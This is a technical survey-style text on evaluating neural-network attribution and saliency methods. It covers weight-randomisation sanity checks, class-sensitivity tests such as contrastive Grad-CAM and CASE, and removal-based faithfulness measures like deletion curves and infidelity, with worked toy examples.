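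Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Each column of the product is a non-negative mixture of the previous columns, so the columns can only move closer together. The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but in a simulation with layer sizes taken from VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. They also fed pairs of random relevance vectors into the real networks. For $\alpha1\beta0$ on the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity of the results was above 0.999999, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

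Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.4\\0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

turns (1,0) and (0,1) into (0.6,0.4) and (−0.4,0.6), which are still at right angles and stay that way however many layers follow. DeepLIFT, a method that passes back differences from a reference input, lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it passed. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, it converged like the others. Having some negative entries isn't always enough, though, since LRP still converged with its most common setting that includes them, $\alpha2\beta1$. Another LRP rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient in many ReLU networks, and it doesn't converge at all. A statement that "LRP fails the check" therefore means little unless it names the rule.

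This account doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because that method also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU instead of only multiplying matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory for both kinds of method, based on how the layers' weights align. According to this theory, the attributions change if randomisation destroys the alignment. Methods that use the ordinary gradient don't have the convergence problem, and neither do methods such as LIME and occlusion that use only the model's outputs.

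### How a sound method can fail

An explanation method can depend on the model and still produce similar heatmaps before and after randomisation. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to the digit, and an accurate method would highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the check in this way.

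They designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, some digits had a rectangle or a circle added, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the addition. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the same group of classes. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. The evidence consists of example heatmaps, but the point about single-object images is convincing. These comparisons don't rule out that Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layers, because every layer of the random networks was random.

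Randomising from the output down has a separate problem, because it leaves much of the network unchanged. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything above layer 12. Features such as grass and the surface of a lake received little relevance both before and after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap has to leave the grass blank in both cases.

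Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. According to a theorem by Binder and colleagues, if the weights are random, the chance that the strong inputs have a positive total and the weak inputs have a larger one is at most about 3%. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the original ones. Since the network had changed only partly, an explanation that changed completely would have been inaccurate.

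### How an uninformative method can pass

Noise gets excellent marks in this check. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares their average values by a term that compares their patterns. The second term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, so this term is close to zero and the heatmaps count as completely different. Rank correlation has the same weakness. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass, although its heatmaps would explain nothing.

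Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. Binder and colleagues compared methods on three networks and found that the gradient did better than Guided Backpropagation in the weight-randomisation check but clearly worse when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the prediction fell. They conclude that the check can establish whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. That seems right, because passing shows that a method depends on the model, but lower similarity after randomisation doesn't show that the method is better.

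### Proposed repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the weight check. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the layers starting from the input. Fifty copies were enough for fairly steady results. The averaging made the gradient's heatmaps look much more similar before and after randomisation, as one would expect if noise had made the method look more sensitive to the weights than it was. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the differences remained.

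Efficient MPRT uses entropy instead of similarity. It sorts the attribution values into bins and calculates the entropy of the histogram, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network. If the shares in four bins go from (0.7,0.1,0.1,0.1) to (0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25), the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, or by 47%. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise because the explanation of a random network should have less information to display.

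Entropy does not depend on where the values are, so a heatmap that moved from one side of the image to the other would score zero. Both repairs also fail to detect methods that converge to rank one, because these methods respond to the layers near the input, which are randomised either first or together with all the others. Neither repair can replace a test that randomises only the last layers.

Researchers have been slow to act on the criticism. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still randomises its image model from the output down and reports absolute rank and Pearson correlations. The heatmaps changed considerably, but the Pearson correlation was higher than the rank correlation, which is a good reason to report more than one measure. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list failures of these checks among the common problems of attribution methods.

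### Running and reporting the check

It's best to run the check twice, once with every layer randomized and once with only the last layer or two randomized. When every layer is random, any similarity between the two heatmaps can't come from shared learned features. Randomizing only the last layers reveals methods that ignore them. The analyst should explain the same class each time, because software that switches to the new top prediction will change the heatmap for that reason alone. The report should also include how much the logits changed, since an unchanged heatmap isn't a failure if the output barely changed.

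If a method's signs carry meaning, it is better to compare signed attributions, and also absolute values if readers will see those. Binder and colleagues divide each heatmap by a measure of the typical size of its values before comparing. Hedström and colleagues prefer this to rescaling each heatmap by its minimum and maximum, which lets a few extreme pixels set the scale. Images with several objects make a better test than images with one.

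No source establishes how many times to re-initialise the weights. Binder and colleagues show five random draws in their VGG-16 example. Five is a sensible minimum, and the spread of the results matters as much as their average. Sixt and colleagues used 200 images and reported confidence intervals. The report should also name the distribution used to draw the random weights. Adebayo and colleagues used a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

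A similarity of 0.3 means little without something to compare it with. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, criticise the original check for having no threshold. They propose counting heatmaps as similar at an SSIM of 0.99 or more, a value taken from research on how people perceive image quality, which makes the check very lenient. For a whole dataset, they average $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ over layers and images and require the result to be only 0.01 or more. In a network with 17 layers, the average would exceed 0.01 if one layer gave an SSIM of 0.8 and the other 16 had no effect.

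Two measured comparison values are more informative. The lower is the similarity between a real heatmap and random noise, which Adebayo and colleagues found to be very close to zero on all their measures over 50 images. The upper is the similarity between two heatmaps from the same trained network, computed with different random seeds or with faint noise added to the input. If the upper value is only 0.3, a similarity of 0.3 after randomisation could be due to noise alone, and the check is inconclusive.

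For an imaginary network, the result might read: "We applied IG to the logit of the originally predicted class for 200 images and kept the signs of the attributions. The mean rank correlation with the original heatmap was 0.03 with all weights random and 0.22 with only the last layer random (0.18 to 0.26 over five re-initialisations). For comparison, it was 0.81 between heatmaps of the same image with and without faint noise, and 0.00 for random heatmaps. The correlation between the original and new logits was 0.01 under both weight randomisations. IG's heatmaps therefore depend on this network's learned weights, including those of its last layer."

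## Checking that the explanation depends on the class

Randomising the weights shows whether an explanation depends on the trained network, but not whether it is class sensitive, that is, whether it changes as it should when the output for a different class is explained. For example, a method that highlighted the pixels that most activate the inner layers would respond to new weights, and so could pass the randomisation checks, but it would give the same heatmap for every class.

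Class sensitivity matters when someone wants to know why the network chose one class over another. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), argue that people who ask for an explanation of a classification usually want to know this. If the heatmaps for two heart conditions both cover the heart on an X-ray, they don't help a doctor choose between the conditions. The problem doesn't arise for a model with a single output, such as a predicted price or a yes-or-no logit. The logit already compares the two answers.

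### Two classes can share evidence

The three-feature model from the first section had a score of $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ for class A. Suppose it also has a class B, with the score

$$3x_1 + x_2(1-x_3)$$

At the input (1,1,1), A scores 5 and B scores 3, so the model predicts A. Both score 0 at the reference (0,0,0). The gradient of B's score along IG's path is 3 for $x_1$, $1-\alpha$ for $x_2$ and $-\alpha$ for $x_3$. These average 3, 0.5 and −0.5.

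| Score explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| A minus B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

$x_1$ ranks first in the lists for both classes, and the two lists have a correlation of 0.96. Both rows are correct, because the model uses $x_1$ in the same way for A and B, but someone who saw only the first two rows might wrongly conclude that IG ignores the class.

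The third row explains the choice between A and B. Setting $x_1$ to 0 takes 3 points from each class, so A is still ahead by 2. Setting $x_3$ to 0 leaves A with 3 points and B with 4, so the prediction changes to B. $x_3$ therefore decides the outcome, although it ranks joint second in A's list and last in B's.

Overlap between two explanations can therefore be accurate, and removing it from A's explanation would make the explanation of A's score wrong. To answer the contrastive question, the analyst should explain the difference between the two scores. With IG, an analyst who already has both attributions only needs to subtract one from the other, because IG is linear.

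### Choosing what to subtract

Explaining the difference between two logits also avoids a problem with single-logit heatmaps, which can be very different for networks with identical probabilities. Because of this problem, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own. The logits of such networks differ only by the same amount added to every logit, and that amount cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

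With more than two classes, the analyst has to decide which rivals to subtract. Wang and Wang compare three options. Mean contrast subtracts the average explanation of all the other classes, max contrast subtracts that of the strongest rival, and their own weighted contrast gives each rival $s$ a weight based on its probability:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_t}$$

Here $t$ is the class being explained. If it has a probability of 0.6 and the other two classes have 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

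For the plain gradient, weighted contrast is the same as explaining the probability instead of the logit, apart from a constant factor. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big)$$

The same holds for Grad-CAM if the analyst keeps the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards. It doesn't hold exactly for IG, because the weights depend on the probabilities, which change along the path from the reference.

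Wang and Wang illustrate the effect with a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a network misclassified as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 73% for the fulmar and 22% for the albatross. Grad-CAM on the logits highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as counting against the albatross should have raised its probability, but the probability fell below 5%. With weighted contrast, the same procedure raised it to 84%.

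In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments and got similar results. On bird photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%, they kept only the pixels that favoured this runner-up and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 29% to 46% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76% with the contrastive version. When the runner-up's probability was below 10%, the regions that favoured the top class were about equally effective with either version, because the other classes were then all improbable and their explanations largely cancelled out.

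These results favour weighted contrast partly because the experiments measure success by changes in probability. As Eriksson and colleagues point out, a method that explains the probability should do better on that measure than one that explains the logit. The experiments do show that the two heatmaps explain different quantities.

For a misclassified image, it's best to subtract the true class directly. Someone debugging the network wants that comparison, but weighted contrast would give the true class almost no weight if the network assigned it a very low probability.

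### Comparing the most and least likely classes

The simplest measure of class sensitivity is the correlation between the heatmaps for the network's most likely and least likely classes. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, calculated it for the image network VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. The least likely class is almost never in the picture, so they expected its heatmap to be uninformative and the correlation to be near zero. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer they tested.

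Some methods, including Grad-CAM, had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues think this is because the network has learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other. If so, a negative correlation is not a fault in the method, just as $x_3$ correctly has opposite signs for A and B.

In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) applied the measure to seven methods, using two networks and two sets of photographs. They treat a low correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since random noise would also score zero.

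A large average distance between the heatmaps for two classes can make a method look more class sensitive than it is. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) measured this distance for two fixed classes on 1,000 images. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, had a larger average distance than Guided Backpropagation. But when they inspected individual examples, its two heatmaps were sometimes almost identical. In the other cases, one heatmap was blank because that class had a negative logit, and these blank heatmaps had produced the large average.

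Explaining both the most and least likely classes takes little compute and detects methods that ignore the class. This test provides little evidence of whether a method can distinguish between two plausible classes, which is usually what users need.

### Planting the evidence

Nobody knows whether the network uses different evidence for two classes in a natural photograph. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by creating the evidence themselves. They keep the network's weights fixed, start from an image of random noise, and adjust a small patch until it activates class $a$, while penalising any effect on class $b$.

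They use two set-ups. In the first, the image contains one patch, which matters for $a$ but not for $b$. For each class they divide the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it, and then correlate the two ratios across images. In the second, the image contains a patch for each class, and a good explanation should move from one patch to the other when the class changes. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the attributions of pixel $i$ in the heatmaps for $a$ and $b$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the patches planted for $a$ and $b$. The measure is

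$$\frac{\sum_{i\in p\cup q}\min(u_i,v_i)}{\sum_{i\in p}u_i+\sum_{i\in q}v_i}$$

The measure is 1 if the heatmaps are identical and 0 if each covers only its own patch. For example, if each patch is a single pixel, the heatmap for $a$ might have the value 8 on its own patch and 2 on the other, and the heatmap for $b$ might have 7 on its own and 3 on the other. The measure is then (3 + 2)/(8 + 7), or about 0.33.

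The table gives these results next to the correlations from Li and colleagues. Lower values mean more class sensitivity in every column.

| Method | Most and least likely class (Li) | Two patches (Khakzar) | One patch (Khakzar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| IG | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.23 | – | – |
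| Occlusion | −0.10 | – | – |
| RISE (averages random masks, weighted by the score) | −0.24 | – | – |
| Extremal Perturbation (finds a small region that preserves the prediction) | – | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| IBA (adds noise to hidden features) | – | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ (weights the gradients differently) | – | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| DeepSHAP (approximates Shapley values by backpropagation) | – | 0.51 | 0.93 |
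| FullGrad (combines gradients and biases from all layers) | – | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Extremal Perturbation did best with two patches but much worse with one. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods that remove parts of the input may converge on the only predictive pattern available, even when that pattern predicts another class. Only Grad-CAM did well in both set-ups.

The one-patch measure uses a correlation, which ignores scale. If the ratio for $b$ were always a tenth of the ratio for $a$, the correlation would be 1, even though the method gave the patch far less credit for $b$. The images are also unlike anything in the network's training data, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on photographs.

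The layer matters too. For Grad-CAM++, the two-patch measure rose from 0.47 at the last stage of a ResNet to 0.98 at the first. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM itself has this problem because it averages the gradient over the whole image, so every position gets the same weights. If a layer's activations respond to cats and dogs alike, the heatmap doesn't distinguish between them.

### Comparing the two likeliest classes

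Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, make a harder test by comparing the two classes the network considers most likely. For each image, they make a heatmap for each class, select the top 5% of pixels in each heatmap, and calculate the share that the two selections have in common. Two unrelated random heatmaps would share about 5% of their selected pixels.

They tested their own method, CASE, and five existing methods from the CAM (class activation mapping) family, which includes Grad-CAM. The networks were ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large. For each combination of network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly.

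Their null hypothesis is that the median overlap is at least 50%. They test it with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares the ranks above and below. A method passes if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that overlaps this low would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true. These are the p-values for ImageNet:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
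|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

The existing methods failed in 10 of 20 cases. Grad-CAM and AblationCAM passed only on DenseNet, where every method passed. Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and every method passed each time.

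The DenseNet result came from the last convolutional layer, however, and depended on that choice. When Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM and LayerCAM failed with p-values of 1, and only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed. Fewer than 20 channels were active per class in the convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer, and they conclude that sparse, selective layers give more class-specific heatmaps.

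Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer of DenseNet-201 may differ between classes because they show only a small, specialised part of the network's computation. Each DenseNet layer appends its output to those of earlier layers, and the last convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so a heatmap from that layer leaves out most of the evidence. The failures at the normalisation layer are therefore probably the better guide to the whole network.

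### What a pass or a fail means

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the class. For Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, the p-value of 0.87 is inconclusive. The p-values of 1 are more informative, because in a one-sided test they mean that the overlaps were clearly above the 50% threshold. A test in the opposite direction would almost certainly have shown that the typical overlap was significantly above 50%.

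Explanations for two classes may overlap heavily and still be accurate. The two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and a network may recognise both by the same muzzle. In the three-feature model, $x_1$ is the top feature for both A and B, so the top-feature overlap is 100% even though IG is exact. Williamson and colleagues write that explanations for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than those for a terrier and a poodle, but their test applies the same threshold to every pair.

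This also explains why Grad-CAM did well in the tests by Li and Khakzar but failed on three of the four networks here. The Li and Khakzar tests used either a class that was absent from the image or evidence planted separately for each class. Grad-CAM can distinguish a cat from a dog beside it but still highlight the same region for two kinds of cat.

The p-values also don't show how large the overlap is. With several hundred images, a median of 45% and a median of 5% could both give a p-value below 0.0001. Williamson and colleagues show the overlaps as histograms but don't tabulate the medians. The test also only tests the median if the overlaps are spread symmetrically around it. If 60 images have an overlap of 55% and 40 have none, the p-value is below 0.01 and the method passes, even though the median is 55%.

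Coarse or blank heatmaps can distort the results further. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid, so the top 5% covers about two and a half cells, and a small shift in the peak can change the overlap a lot. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet, although Williamson and colleagues describe its example heatmaps for that network as often identical or absent. Blank heatmaps inflated the distances for deep Taylor decomposition, and they may have helped ScoreCAM pass in the same way.

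### How CASE removes shared evidence

CASE changes the gradients that Grad-CAM uses. It first looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class on validation images, and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the target's gradient $\gamma$ that points in the same direction as this average $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle\gamma,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

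The heatmap comes from multiplying the remainder by the layer's activations and keeping the positive part. Using 1, 5 or 10 confused classes instead of 3 made little difference.

CASE's formula removes a direction that classes share, which is different from explaining the difference between their scores. In the three-feature model at (1,1,1), the gradient is (3,2,2) for A and (3,0,−1) for B. The formula subtracts 0.7 times B's gradient from A's, which leaves (0.9,2,2.7), while the difference between the gradients is (0,2,3). The formula therefore gives $x_1$ some credit, although $x_1$ has no effect on the choice between A and B. The multiplier also changes from input to input, so the result doesn't explain any fixed score. Finally, the formula removes what the target class shares with the classes it is most often confused with. These frequently include the runner-up, so a low overlap is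 partly due to the formula itself.

Williamson and colleagues therefore also blanked out the top 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the network's confidence, a common test of faithfulness. On ConvNeXt, CASE caused a drop of 20.5 percentage points, significantly more than AblationCAM (17.0) and LayerCAM (16.9). On ResNet and DenseNet there were no significant differences. On VGG, CASE's drop of 13.2 points was significantly smaller than those of LayerCAM (15.4) and ScoreCAM (14.7). According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but the paper's table lists a drop of only 10.2 points for Grad-CAM++.

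They explain the losses on VGG by noting that distinctive pixels aren't always the ones that most influence confidence. This can happen in the three-feature model if we add a class C whose score is always 2. The probability of A is then 84%, and setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it to 47%, because A loses 3 points and C loses none. $x_1$ doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but it matters for choosing A over C. So a larger drop in confidence doesn't prove that a heatmap is better at separating the two leading classes.

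### What to run and report

It makes sense to begin with pairs of classes for which the right answer is clearest.

| Pair | What a faithful method should show | What near-identical heatmaps suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least likely class | Different or opposite evidence | The method ignores the class |
| Two unrelated objects in one image | Mainly the object that belongs to each class | The method or the chosen layer loses class information, or the network relies on shared context |
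| Two likeliest classes | Possibly the same evidence | Nothing by themselves; explain the difference in scores |

The report should name the class pairs and say how the analyst chose them, which score and layer were used, and whether the comparison kept the signs. It should give the median overlap or correlation with its spread, and the number of blank heatmaps. As with the randomisation checks, the result is easier to interpret alongside values from random heatmaps and from repeated heatmaps for the same class. If the sample includes both unrelated and similar classes, separate figures for each are more informative than one average.

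For a contrastive explanation, the report should also name the rival class and check the result against the gap between the two scores. For the three-feature model, the report might read: "A leads B by 2 points. Relative to an all-zero input, IG attributes 1.5 points to $x_3$, 0.5 to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$. Setting $x_3$ to 0 puts B ahead by 1 point, while setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the gap unchanged."

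## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

An explanation that changes with the weights and the class can still attribute the score to the wrong features. Removal tests compare the attribution with the network's behavior. If a feature contributed a lot to the score, removing it should lower the score a lot.

Like a Shapley value calculation, a removal test has to replace the removed parts of the input with something, such as grey, blur or noise, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

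### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top-ranked features a few at a time, running the network after each step, until nothing of the original input is left.
3. Plot the score against the share of the input replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.

An insertion test starts from the fully replaced input and restores the features in the same order. If $S_k$ is the score after step $k$ of $K$, the area is

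$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{S_0+S_K}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}S_k\right)$$

A good ranking makes the score fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so a small deletion area and a large insertion area are better. For the model $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), with a replacement value of 0, the result depends only on the position of $x_1$ in the ranking:

| Position of $x_1$ | Deletion scores | Area | Insertion scores | Area |
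|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 2.83 |
| Second | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 1.83 |
| Last | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 2.83 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 1.50 |
| Average of all orders | | 2.06 | | 2.06 |

IG and occlusion both rank $x_1$ first, so they get the same scores even though their attribution values differ. An attribution of (100,2,1) would also get those scores, because the curves depend only on the ranking.

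Papers run the test in different ways. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps, includes both endpoints, tracks the probability of the explained class and fills removed areas with the mean colour of the training images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that read both images and text, saves computation by removing at most 20 groups of features, and ranks them by absolute attribution. With absolute values, a feature that counts strongly against the class is among the first removed. Removing it raises the score, so a correct attribution can produce a poor deletion curve.

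*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes a single score by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It also optimises its attributions directly for these two curves, so high scores on them are weak evidence of anything beyond successful optimisation. The paper evaluates with two kinds of replacement for the removed input because the results are sensitive to that choice. It also reports the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class.

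### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two related measures are common for text. Huang and Chan cite the ERASER benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for both. Let $r$ be the set of top-ranked features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = S(x) - S(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = S(x) - S(r \text{ only})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the score falls sharply without the chosen features, and low sufficiency, because those features alone nearly reproduce the score. In the three-feature model, let $r$ contain $x_1$ and $x_2$. Removing them lowers the score from 5 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 5, the best possible value. Keeping only them gives a score of 3, so sufficiency is 2. The feature $x_2$ is necessary for the other 2 points, but it produces them only together with $x_3$.

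Papers differ in what they call these tests and in whether a higher score is better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls the same two tests "disruption" and "recovery". *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the output is preserved instead of how much is lost, so in that paper a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. A table of results therefore needs an arrow or a sentence to show whether higher or lower scores are better.

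Deletion and insertion tests can produce the same result, so it also helps to check that they differ. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) tests a classifier that detects dementia from language. For deletion, it subtracts the probability with the top tokens masked from the original probability. For insertion, it starts with the selected tokens masked and measures how much the probability rises when they are restored. If the starting input masks only those tokens, restoring them recreates the original text, and both formulas give the same number. Insertion adds information only if the starting input also masks other tokens.

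### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers as well as the ranking. Their measure, infidelity, treats the attribution as a forecast of how far the score will fall:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\Phi - \big(S(x) - S(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the attribution, $I$ is the change the test subtracts from the input, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many such changes. Multiplying each drawn change by the attributions gives the predicted fall in the network's output, and running the network on the changed input gives the actual fall. The score is the average squared difference between the two, so a lower score is better.

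With a replacement value of 0, the three-feature model gives these results:

| Removed | Actual fall | IG predicts | Occlusion predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Infidelity, single features** | | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Infidelity, pairs** | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

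Occlusion does better than IG if the test removes one feature at a time, but worse if it removes pairs. Occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature because it computes each feature's value by removing that feature. When the test removes $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, however, occlusion counts the 2 points from their product twice.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each of several well-known methods minimises infidelity for a different kind of change to the input: the gradient for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature entirely, and the Shapley value for a particular weighting of random subsets. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

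An attribution can mislead even with zero infidelity. Minimising infidelity amounts to fitting a linear model to the observed falls. When features are removed in pairs, the best fit is (4,1,1), which predicts all three rows correctly. But it gives $x_1$ 4 points, when $x_1$ is worth exactly 3 whatever the other features are. Anyone who reports infidelity should therefore give it separately for small and large removals.

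For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches instead of random scattered pixels. They argue that removing scattered pixels is not very meaningful because the surrounding pixels carry almost the same information.

The formula also requires attributions per unit of input. Suppose a feature in a linear model has a value of 2 and a weight of 3. IG with a zero reference gives it an attribution of 6. Multiplying 6 by the 2 removed from the input predicts that the output will fall by 12, but it falls by only 6. The analyst has to divide each IG value by the feature's difference from the reference before using the formula.

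A popular alternative, faithfulness correlation, replaces the squared error with the correlation between predicted and actual falls. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* computes it over 100 random subsets, each containing about 5% of the input values. Errors of scale do not affect correlation. In the table above, it is exactly 1 for both methods, for single features and for pairs, so it would show none of the differences that infidelity does.

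### When the altered input is unlike anything the network has seen

In any of these tests, the score can also fall just because the altered input is out of distribution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

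Removal can also reveal differences between models that never show up on real data. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal in the training data, both 0 or both 1. The models $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ and $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ then agree on every example. If a test changes only $x_2$ from 1 to 0, the first model's output falls by 2 and the second's by 1. Each result is true of its model, but it describes behaviour on an input that training never covered. Which formula a network learns could depend on its random starting weights.

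Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the replacement value matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet validation images, and computed deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 explanations. They compared 11 replacements of four kinds:

- single colours: zero, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or a random colour
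- noise: uniform or normal
- local material: the image's own mean colour, or its pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image
- spectral changes, which scramble either the magnitudes or the phases of the image's frequencies.

Deletion's ranking of the methods changed so much between replacements that an author could favour a particular method by choosing which replacement to use. Deletion was just as unreliable when the comparison was repeated on a vision transformer, a different type of network, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations.

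The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet50 and slightly unstable on the transformer. A steadier ranking doesn't make insertion trustworthy. Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion begins with a fully replaced image, so it favours whichever method brings the input close to the training data fastest.

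Picard and colleagues also argue that the instability arises even for a linear score, $\sum_i w_ix_i$. If the replacement value is zero, removing feature $i$ lowers the score by $w_ix_i$, so the best order ranks features by $w_ix_i$. IG with a zero reference, occlusion, RISE and the input multiplied by the gradient all produce that order. If the test instead adds noise to the feature, only the weight $w_i$ matters. They conclude that the best methods are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

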